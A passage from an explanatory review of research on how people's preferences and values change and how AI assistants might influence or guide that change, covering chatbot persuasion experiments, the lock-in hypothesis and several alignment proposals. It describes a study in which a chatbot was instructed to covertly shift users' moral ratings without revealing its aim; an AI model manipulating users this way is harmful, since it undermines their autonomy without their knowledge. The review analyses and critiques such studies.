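This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers compared the 153 participants who scored low on both kinds of consistency with the 147 who scored high on both. A Bradley-Terry model trained on each person's own answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the inconsistent group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. When the researchers trained the personal models on one session and tested them on later ones, errors for the inconsistent group generally rose as participants answered more questions.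 The rise was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

### Telling noise from a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals weren't just random noise, because people changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult. But someone whose preferences never changed would do the same. With her September taste, Ruth picks one film nine times in ten under the Bradley-Terry formula, so she departs from her usual choice 10% of the time without any change in what she likes. Such reversals are more common when the two options' scores are closer, occurring 6% of the time at a gap of about 2.8 and 20% of the time at a gap of about 1.4.

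The timing of the reversals is more informative than their number. Two choices Ruth makes in the same month, whether June or September, will differ 18% of the time, but a June choice will differ from a September choice 82% of the time. If her taste had stayed the same, all three figures would be 18%. Researchers can therefore estimate noise by repeating a question within one session, and look for change by checking whether answers differ more often between sessions than within them. Keswani and colleagues collected both kinds of repeat, but their consistency measure combines them.

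Their other results do give some sign of change. Constant noise would not make the models agree less over longer gaps or make predictions worse over time. But growing boredom could do both, since a participant who answers carefully in the first session and carelessly in the last will look like someone whose values have changed.

One of the paper's measures makes change look more certain than it is. The measure rises with every session for the inconsistent group, but it adds up all the shifts in a person's weights between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall and would rise even if the weights just bounced back and forth.

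A steady trend can be ambiguous too. The most consistent participants relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. A woman who starts by weighing all eight facts and ends by looking mainly at years of life gained may be tired, or she may have worked out what she cares about. A system that learns from her should give more weight to her early answers if she is tired, and to her later ones if she has worked out what she cares about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't reveal which of these happened, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Their own participants explained their strategies only at the end of the fifth session, too late to show how anyone's reasons had developed.

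The study lasted a little over eight days for those who completed every session, and none of the participants' choices affected a real patient. It provides little evidence about how values develop over years. But it does show that a developer can collect several hundred careful answers from one person and still not know whether a reversed answer means the person made a mistake or changed their mind.

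### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

An experiment with a suitable comparison group can separate a chatbot's influence from ordinary variation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

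After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. In the other four, which served as controls, a different chatbot made small talk on subjects such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

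The researchers told the persuasive chatbot to try to make people stricter if their first rating was below 5 and more lenient if it was above 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It used questions and comparisons without revealing its aim.

The table shows the average ratings of the 26 people who completed the follow-up and had experienced persuasion in both directions.

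| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the conversations changed people's core moral values and that the effect grew over the two weeks. Their tests don't support the claim about growth, because the ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those right after the conversations.

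Regression to the mean could also explain the shifts themselves. Suppose Mei usually thinks the teacher's act deserves a 4, but her answers vary between 3 and 5 from day to day. If she says 3 today, her next answer will probably be higher, even if nobody talks to her about it. The chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and they would tend to move in those directions without it.

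The flat average for small talk doesn't rule this out, because it combines low and high ratings. Its starting point is therefore close to the middle of the scale, and upward and downward drifts could cancel. The same problem affects the study's overall index of persuasion. For persuasive conversations, the index counts movement in the chatbot's chosen direction as positive, but for small talk it counts any rise as positive and any fall as negative, whatever the first rating was.

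Teng and colleagues addressed this objection in a supplementary analysis that split the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes of conversation, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued about did. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, but it would be stronger if the control conversations had been about the same acts. After five minutes of talking about cats and dogs, participants could remember their first rating and repeat it, whereas those who had discussed the act had reason to reconsider. Part of the effect may come from reconsidering the act rather than from the chatbot's arguments.

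The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings in the small-talk group fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the control ratings were moving in the direction the chatbot had pushed the others. For low ratings, the difference between the groups over this period wasn't significant. The paper doesn't give the most important comparison, which is between each persuaded group and its matched controls from the first rating to the last.

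Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every act would remove the problem. Some people who began at 7 would then hear arguments for a stricter view and others for a more lenient one. Regression to the mean would affect both groups equally, so any difference between them two weeks later would be due to the chatbot.

The paper also reports that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, on the evidence that they found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

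### Ten minutes with a chatbot that takes no side

The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) were not meant to persuade. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas posted online. One was whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

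Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. For the middle one, three groups of 50 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The researchers told the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for any value. A fourth group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma.

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, are easy to pursue together, and opposite ones, such as independence and conformity, tend to conflict. People read short descriptions of someone's aims and rate how much they resemble that person, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the average for social values, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition, from the average for personal ones, such as success and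 independence. They then compared how this score changed in each chat group with how it changed among the readers:

$$\text{effect at stage } p = (\mu_{\text{chat},p} - \mu_{\text{chat},1}) - (\mu_{\text{read},p} - \mu_{\text{read},1})$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average score, stage 1 is the first dilemma, and $p$ is the second or third. After the conversations, the chat groups had moved towards personal values, relative to the readers, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. By the next dilemma, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The differences shrank partly because the readers' scores rose slightly throughout the session.

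This design avoids the main problems with the Hong Kong experiment. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so regression to the mean should affect every group alike. They divided the questionnaire into three sets of different questions, which prevented people from repeating remembered answers. Average scores on some values differed between the sets by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect, but the researchers varied the order of the sets in the same way in every group and adjusted for the differences.

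The cause of the shift is less clear. The chat groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the middle task than the readers, so the extra thinking might have mattered more than anything the chatbots wrote. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction may reflect a Western, individualist slant in the models, which other researchers have documented. They didn't test this explanation. All three models pushed in the same direction, but talking through a conflict between ambition and duty could also have produced that result.

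Most of the shift came from higher scores for achievement and power. People did not become noticeably less concerned about others. Their scores for concern for others fell only relative to their other answers, which had risen overall.

### What the two experiments measured

| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | How immoral particular acts were | How closely they resembled people with various aims |
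| The chatbot's instructions | Change the rating without revealing the aim | Help with reasoning and recommend nothing |
| What the control group did | Talked about something unrelated | Read a fixed text about the same dilemma |
| Immediate shift | 1.25 points stricter or 0.39 more lenient, on a nine-point scale | 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal values |
| Later result | Ratings still shifted after two weeks, but perhaps partly through regression to the mean | No detectable difference by the next task |

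A person can change their judgement of a particular act without changing any of their values. The persuasive chatbot's instructions suggested mentioning pressures on the wrongdoer, missing information or whether the harm could be undone. Someone who then judges the manager less harshly may care about fairness as much as before but understand what happened differently. As with the lottery tickets, that would not be a fundamental preference change. The researchers had also chosen acts that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale, where opinions probably change most easily.

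Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The persuasive conversations shifted these ratings slightly at first, but the overall difference from small talk had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that punishment is a separate kind of judgement and that the chatbot wasn't trying to change it. Still, if people had come to hold a new moral value, it would probably have affected more than the judgement the chatbot was arguing about.

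Rahman and colleagues measured general values, which are closer to what "core values" usually means, but the shift didn't last through the session. They interpret it as a change in which values were active while people were thinking about the dilemma, which is different from a lasting change in what people value.

A temporary shift can still have lasting consequences. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a job offer and accepts it that evening decides while the shift is in effect. Temporary shifts are also a problem for reward learning. If an assistant asks about a user's values at the end of a long conversation, it may record priorities that the conversation has just brought to mind. If it then acts on those priorities for months, it could be treating a passing mood as the user's lasting values. Rahman and colleagues recommend asking before the conversation, or again after a delay.

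To show that a chatbot had changed someone's core values, researchers would need a general measure of values, a matched comparison group and a follow-up of months or years. They would also want to see the change in decisions that the chatbot had never discussed. Adults' values usually change slowly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year panel study, lists wars, economic crises, ageing, and events such as marriage or parenthood as proposed causes of change. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time.

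A lasting change would not necessarily be bad. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to judge changes in political opinion by comparing them with those in deliberative polls, where members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it together. Across 65 policy questions and 4,088 conversations with chatbots, opinions tended to shift similarly to how they had in earlier polls. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the chatbots did. No equally convenient standard exists for judging how a person's values should develop.

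### Whether chatbots could fix a society's values in place

A chatbot might also keep people's values from changing. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an experiment that tracked the opinions of both people and chatbots during conversations, warns that chatbots that adapt too readily to users may reinforce their existing views. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole populations. Developers train chatbots on what people write, people pick up ideas from the chatbots, and developers train new versions on what those people write next. Qiu and colleagues propose that this loop could make some beliefs and values dominant and very hard to dislodge. Their term "lock-in" describes this state of a population, whereas the recommender that kept showing Bob conspiracy videos locked in one person.

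They use a mathematical model to explain how this could happen. Each of $N-1$ people tries to estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. They report their estimates to an AI, which combines them and sends back the result. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own estimates, so they count those estimates twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from this overconfidence and passes it on.

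Let $\lambda_1$ be how much the AI trusts each person and $\lambda_2$ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as their own belief. The group will almost certainly fail to reach the right answer, however much evidence it collects, if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. If trust is low enough to keep the product below 1, everyone eventually finds the truth. Large populations won't necessarily cross the threshold, because people may give less weight to each opinion as the group grows. Fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge also work against lock-in.

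This result is about beliefs that can be true or false. It shows how a group can become confident in a wrong number, but the question of how much a society should value tradition may have no correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues studied opinions about values by simulating 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person started with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate, for example on whether a falling population would be good for future generations. In every round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised everyone's opinions. They then revised their own views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. On all four topics, the opinions were varied at the start but ended up bunched near one extreme.

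The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the simulation's rules made agreement likely. The researchers told the simulated people to consult and trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived from outside. Real people also argue with each other and ignore advice. Opinions settled near an extreme rather than in the middle, which is more surprising, but this may reflect how one language model summarises and revises text.

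For evidence from real people, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under broader ones. To measure diversity, they picked two concepts at random and found the narrowest category that contained both. A broader category meant greater diversity. Abortion and euthanasia might both fall under medical ethics, for example, while only a much broader category would contain both abortion and import taxes. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

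The diversity of these value-related concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested whether the trend turned downwards whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, as it should if new versions feed people's own ideas back to them. On the main measure, it did after all three switches they could study. But for the last switch, four of the six measures they tried showed no significant effect.

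A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the drops didn't simply reflect different people joining the site. Diversity fell on all six measures, but the drop was significant on only two, which did not include the main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the time each version appeared. The researchers also assume that the new versions had learned from people similar to WildChat's users. Those users may be unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that they differed from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and warns against generalising from them to the average user.

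A more basic weakness is that the analysis measures what people write to a chatbot, not what they value. Someone who stops asking about religion may have lost interest in it, or may have found that the new version answers such questions badly. A common influence also doesn't always make people more alike. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the chat groups all moved towards personal values, but there was no sign that individuals' rankings of values, or the advice they wrote, became more similar.

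Qiu and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis with a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies for randomly chosen people, much as Stray and colleagues did with social media feeds. Such an experiment could measure people's values directly instead of inferring them from the subjects they raise.

### Children and adolescents

If chatbots affect how values form, the effect should be easiest to find in young people, whose values change more than adults' do. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies that followed 7,126 children and adolescents in six countries. Participants reported their values two to six times, at intervals of three months to two years.

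Children whose first answers fitted Schwartz's circle badly tended to change their values more afterwards, with average correlations of 0.15 to 0.40 depending on the method. Answers fit the circle well when they give similar importance to neighbouring values and different importance to opposite ones, so a child who gives the highest importance to both independence and conformity fits it badly. The link was about as strong in young children as in adolescents.

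Daniel and colleagues suggest that conflicting values are hard to live by, so children revise them. If so, this would be a plausible example of formation. But noise could produce the same correlation. A child who answers the first survey carelessly will seem to have conflicting values, and will also seem to change a lot if they answer the next one carefully. Estimating each child's trend from three or more surveys reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the first survey still contributes to the trend. The correlations estimated this way were somewhat smaller, at 0.15 to 0.29.

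These studies didn't measure AI use. They collected their data between 2011 and 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Research on young people and chatbots has so far mostly concerned mental health. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of those aged 4 to 17 use generative AI every day, and that nearly one in five adolescents say they have used it for emotional support or mental health guidance. Most of the studies it covers surveyed people only once. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of adolescents who use Snapchat's chatbot, also surveyed participants only once, and calls for longer studies of effects such as those on identity. Little is known about what young people do with chatbots in everyday life, according to *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, which recorded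 what they typed into these apps.

One study in the review followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but that dependence didn't predict worse mental health. A single survey would have shown only that poor mental health and dependence on AI went together, and readers might have blamed the AI. Likewise, if a survey found that teenagers who talk to chatbots a lot care more about success, it wouldn't show whether the chatbots had changed them or ambitious teenagers use chatbots more.

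No published study appears to have followed the same adolescents' values over several years while also recording how they use AI. Such a study would need to survey them at least twice within a few days, to estimate how much their answers vary by chance. It would also need an inaction baseline, an estimate of how their values would have developed without AI, which is becoming harder to obtain as fewer teenagers grow up without chatbots. The samples that Daniel and colleagues combined could partly serve as this baseline, since they show how young people's values developed before chatbots were common. But much else in teenagers' lives has changed since then, including a pandemic that began while researchers were still collecting some of the data.

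## Proposals for guiding how preferences change

Lena is 16 and has talked to the same AI assistant nearly every day for two years. She plays the cello well enough to try for a music college, but asks the assistant whether she should give up music for a pharmacy degree, which would be safer. An assistant built on the fixed-reward assumption would look for the answer in her past behaviour. It might recommend music if it counted her hours of practice, or pharmacy if it counted how often she has worried about money this term. But Lena is still forming the preferences that would decide the matter, so her past behaviour may not contain the answer.

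Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a fixed target. They disagree about what an assistant should aim for when its user is changing and who should set the limits.

### An assistant that remembers an earlier Lena

Some of the case for change comes from a mathematical model that Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use to study assistants that stay tied to people's past values. A person's values are a point $V$ in a space of possible values, and the assistant's estimate of them is another point, $M$. A third point, $E$, stands for the values that would serve the person best in current conditions, and it moves as society changes. In the simplest version, with one person and steady social change:

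$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

The dots mean rates of change. The person learns from experience and moves towards $E$ at rate $w$. The assistant's advice reflects the person it remembers, so it pulls them back towards $M$ with strength $\alpha$. Meanwhile, the assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$. If $E$ moves at speed $v$, the person ends up trailing it by a constant distance:

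$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the paper's default settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$, $v = 0.002$), the person trails by 0.08, twice as far as without an assistant. But the assistant's estimate is only 0.02 behind the person, so the person has little reason to think anything is wrong. In the model, people use an assistant less as this gap grows, but at a gap of 0.02 they would still use it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the person and the assistant agree while both fall behind.

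In simulations of 1,000 people, a stronger pull also slowed recovery from sudden social change, especially when the assistants updated slowly. The effect can spread to institutions that partly follow what people value. Suppose institutions adapt to people as quickly as people learn. With the default settings, assistants would then reduce the speed of social change from a half to a third of what outside pressures alone would produce.

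Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive assistant that weakens its pull when the person is far from $E$ and updates its estimate faster. It needs to do both, because if it only weakens its pull, its outdated estimate will draw the person back when the pull returns. An adaptive assistant would stop reminding Lena that at 14 she wanted to be a soloist, and give more weight to what she has said this month.

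The main result follows almost directly from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past, and the strength of that pull isn't based on data from real users. The remedy also depends on $E$ being the right target. If Lena's school and relatives increasingly treat music as a luxury, $E$ may move towards pharmacy, and her love of the cello would then count as a failure to adapt in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that holding on to older values could protect people during a harmful shift, such as the erosion of human rights.

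### Controlling the path, within limits

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran treat alignment as a control problem in which designers regulate how a person's preferences change over time. They don't assume that society is moving in the right direction. Their model tracks the person's beliefs and four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and general values. These can change in response to the assistant's actions, which training determines, and to how it presents options and asks questions, which designers and institutions determine.

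The aim is the person's well-being over the whole path, which includes both how well their life goes and how far it satisfies their preferences. Nobody can observe this directly, so the system has to estimate it. It may pursue its estimate only within five constraints. One is the limit on the size and speed of influence described earlier. The other four are:

- **Inner coherence.** The layers of preference should not conflict too much over time.
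- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not regret the path when looking back from its end.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Under these constraints, the assistant would correct Lena if she believed that hardly any cellists find work. Since her preferences are unsettled, it would also look for a way to postpone the choice, such as studying both chemistry and music for another year. This is good advice, but an assistant trained on her approval might not give it if she wanted a quick answer. Kanwal and Tran prefer such constraints to ParetoUD, which they consider too conservative.

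But a system could satisfy some of the constraints in the wrong way. Suppose Lena's momentary wants favour music with 90% probability and her practical goals favour pharmacy with 90% probability. The conflict between them is 0.53 bits by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure Kanwal and Tran suggest. It falls to zero if her goals come to favour music as strongly as her wants do, but also if she stops enjoying the cello. If Daniel and colleagues are right that children revise values that conflict, an assistant that settles the conflict early might also cut short the process by which Lena forms her own values.

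Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward in Bob's case, because the assistant helps shape the person who later judges the change. The limit on influence reduces this risk, but someone has to choose it. Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, measures and baseline open, and say that their constraints are not uniquely correct. They suggest that the baseline in education might be a human tutor, but a tutor could change Lena a great deal. They call the constraints "meta-preferences", a term that usually means a person's preferences about their own preferences. However, designers choose these constraints, and Lena might not agree with them.

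### The job of a good assistant

Tan and colleagues propose that a system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than satisfy anyone's preferences. For a general assistant, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant, and developers would train it on people's judgements of how such an assistant should behave. It would still learn what Lena likes, but only to help it do its job. It would have no reason to make her easier to please, provided the judges rated its conduct and not her satisfaction.

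Tan and colleagues think a good assistant recognises when options are hard to compare and doesn't claim that one is better. It helps the person make an informed choice and lets their values develop, without manipulating or restricting them. Lena's assistant would therefore explain what each career involves and perhaps suggest that she talk to a pharmacist and an orchestral player. Unlike Kanwal and Tran's assistant, it would not estimate which path would be better for her and work towards it.

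One such set of standards, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), tests whether assistants support people's control over their own lives and lists specific penalties. If Lena said that she valued artistic freedom above money, an assistant would lose five points for pressing her to abandon that value. It would lose three for subtly steering her away from it, including by offering counterarguments she hadn't asked for. But if she said that no cellist has ever earned a living, it would lose seven points for not mentioning that this is false.

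These penalties usefully distinguish correcting a belief from changing a value, but they work better for someone with settled values than for Lena. A good music teacher might well offer her arguments she hadn't asked for, against giving up or against carrying on, because she has not yet heard enough of either kind.

Tan and colleagues say that values should grow through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, but they don't settle which kinds are acceptable, which is where Lena most needs guidance. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. Lena, her parents and the company that sells the assistant might not agree, and an assistant that avoids contested advice would be little help to her.

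### Judging how a value changed

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new value is good. This avoids a problem Dana faced, that she might reach opposite conclusions about the change depending on whether she judged it by her old values or her new ones.

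In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The value is the same, but only the first change seems legitimate. Ammann judges legitimacy mainly by how far the person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. The third person becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender shows them video after video. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody forced them, but they weren't looking for jazz either, and the recommender was probably designed to increase its owner's revenue. Ruth's season at the opera may also be ambiguous.

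Ammann also explains how an assistant could block legitimate change without arguing against it. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which explicit measures narrow what people notice. For example, students who watch their grade averages may pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom. An assistant that compared Lena's options mainly by expected salary and chance of admission could make it harder for her to discover what else she cares about.

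Under Ammann's criteria, the assistant could suggest that Lena spend a week in a hospital pharmacy and a week at a summer music course, as long as it told her why and she could leave either one. This would be fine even if the pharmacy changed her mind overnight. A strict limit on the size and speed of influence might forbid the suggestion but allow the assistant to nudge her covertly towards pharmacy for months. It seems right to allow the suggestion and forbid the covert nudging, as Ammann's criteria would.

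However, some legitimate changes cannot be stopped halfway. Dana cannot pause parenthood if she dislikes how it is changing her values, but few people would call the change illegitimate. People also freely begin things without understanding how they will be affected, so choosing freely to begin isn't enough to make a change legitimate. Ammann describes her account as provisional and accepts that it will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good.

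### Asking people how they want to change

If self-determination matters so much, the assistant could ask Lena how she wants to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference she might state. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as that of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form, such as that of someone who is happy to change through study but not through advertising.

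Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that designers need to know people's preferences about their own preferences to tell welcome influence from unwelcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that uses counterfactual reward learning to serve the tastes he would have had without it would not be rewarded for helping him. Ashton and Franklin would have a recommender predict how an item might change someone and ask them before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people its estimate of their preferences so that they can correct it.

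In December, Lena might tell her assistant that she wants to keep an open mind about music until the spring, and ask it to challenge her reasoning and stop bringing up salaries. The assistant would then follow her instructions. This proposal gives Lena more say over the terms than any of the others.

An experiment suggests that people appreciate recommendations based on what they would like to want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one set of models to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants. The main analysis covered the 2,504 participants for whom the two kinds of model recommended different articles.

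| | Based on actual preferences | Based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The models for ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a celebrity paternity scandal. Participants enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but felt better off for having read them. A system trained on clicks would have learned to recommend the other articles. The experiment tested a single recommendation, so it doesn't show whether anyone's preferences moved towards their ideals. Some people may also have reported the ideals they thought they ought to have.

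Lena's stated wishes could be borrowed in the same way. If she says she wishes she cared more about security, she may be repeating her parents, or two years of conversations with the assistant. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Otherwise, Lena could lose her evenings with the cello because of a vague feeling that she ought to like chemistry. Paul's argument about parenthood suggests a further difficulty with asking for consent, which is that Lena may not understand the change she is agreeing to until she has been through it.

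### When Lena says she has gone off music

In December, most of these assistants would give similar advice. They would correct Lena's factual mistakes, help her explore and avoid pushing her towards either career. They would differ more if she said in March that she no longer cared much about playing.

| Proposal | What the assistant would check | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive alignment (Tomašev and colleagues) | Whether its picture of her is out of date | Update quickly and stop appealing to her old ambition |
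| *Constructive Alignment* | Whether she has changed further or faster than the limits allow, or because of false beliefs | Correct the beliefs and reduce its influence if it has passed a limit |
| Role-based standards (Tan and colleagues) | What a good assistant would do for someone facing a hard choice | Help her think it through without favouring either career |
| Legitimate change (Ammann) | Whether she directed the change and could have stopped it | Accept the change if so, and otherwise help her reconsider it |
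| Stated preferences about change (Ashton and Franklin) | What she said in December about how she wanted to change | Remind her and ask whether she still agrees |

The adaptive assistant would accept Lena's new preference most readily. That would be a mistake if months of its own remarks about job security had put her off music, because it would be treating the effect of its influence as new information about her. An assistant that relied on her December instructions would be more likely to notice the change, but it could give those instructions too much weight over what she wants in March. Ammann's criteria handle this case best, though applying them requires a record of what the assistant said and why, which a company might not want to keep or show her.

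### The charge of paternalism

Critics can fairly ask whether an assistant that guides people's preferences is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with their choices for their own good. *Constructive Alignment* is especially open to this criticism because its system pursues an estimate of well-being that the person may dispute. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist what a user says they want and who has the standing to define flourishing.

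*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence its users, and many of them wanted to make their own decisions. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' well-being, points out that guidance can also backfire because people resist when they feel pushed. But it adds that leaving people to follow their own self-interest doesn't necessarily make them better off.

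The usual argument is that an assistant in constant use will influence people whatever it does. Kanwal and Tran say influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, so the aim should be to govern it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about nudges. An employer can enrol people in a pension unless they opt out, or leave them out unless they opt in, and either default affects how many join. Forcing everyone to choose is also an imposition.

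Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts that this proves as much as Sunstein thinks. People make many choices in roughly the same way however the options are worded, and researchers have to work hard to find wordings that reliably make a difference. Koralus agrees that some defaults are unavoidable, since nobody has time to consider every choice, but he denies that this makes deliberate design unavoidable. Many old cities grew without a plan, so the existence of cities doesn't show that urban planning is inevitable.

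Koralus's evidence about wording may not apply well to a companion that Lena has talked to for two years. Rahman and colleagues found that even chatbots told to recommend nothing shifted people's answers about their values, if only briefly. Koralus's distinction between having an effect and aiming for one is more convincing. If influence is unavoidable, designers should measure it and take responsibility for it, but that doesn't entitle them to choose what Lena should come to want. But if designers know that their assistant is turning teenagers away from music and do nothing about it, they can't excuse themselves by saying they never aimed for that.

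The charge of paternalism is also weaker for a 16-year-old than for an adult. Parents and teachers already try to shape what Lena cares about, and most people would think less of them if they didn't. But they know her, she can argue with them, and they often disagree with one another. A single assistant could give the same slanted advice to millions of teenagers, and the people around them might not have heard anything different. Koralus similarly worries that nudging by AI at scale could become a soft form of totalitarianism.

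He would prefer assistants that ask Socratic questions and let people reach their own judgements. That would suit Lena better than a hidden plan for her well-being. The assistant would still influence her, because it has to choose which question to ask first, and "How would you support yourself?" and "What would you miss?" could start her thinking in opposite directions.
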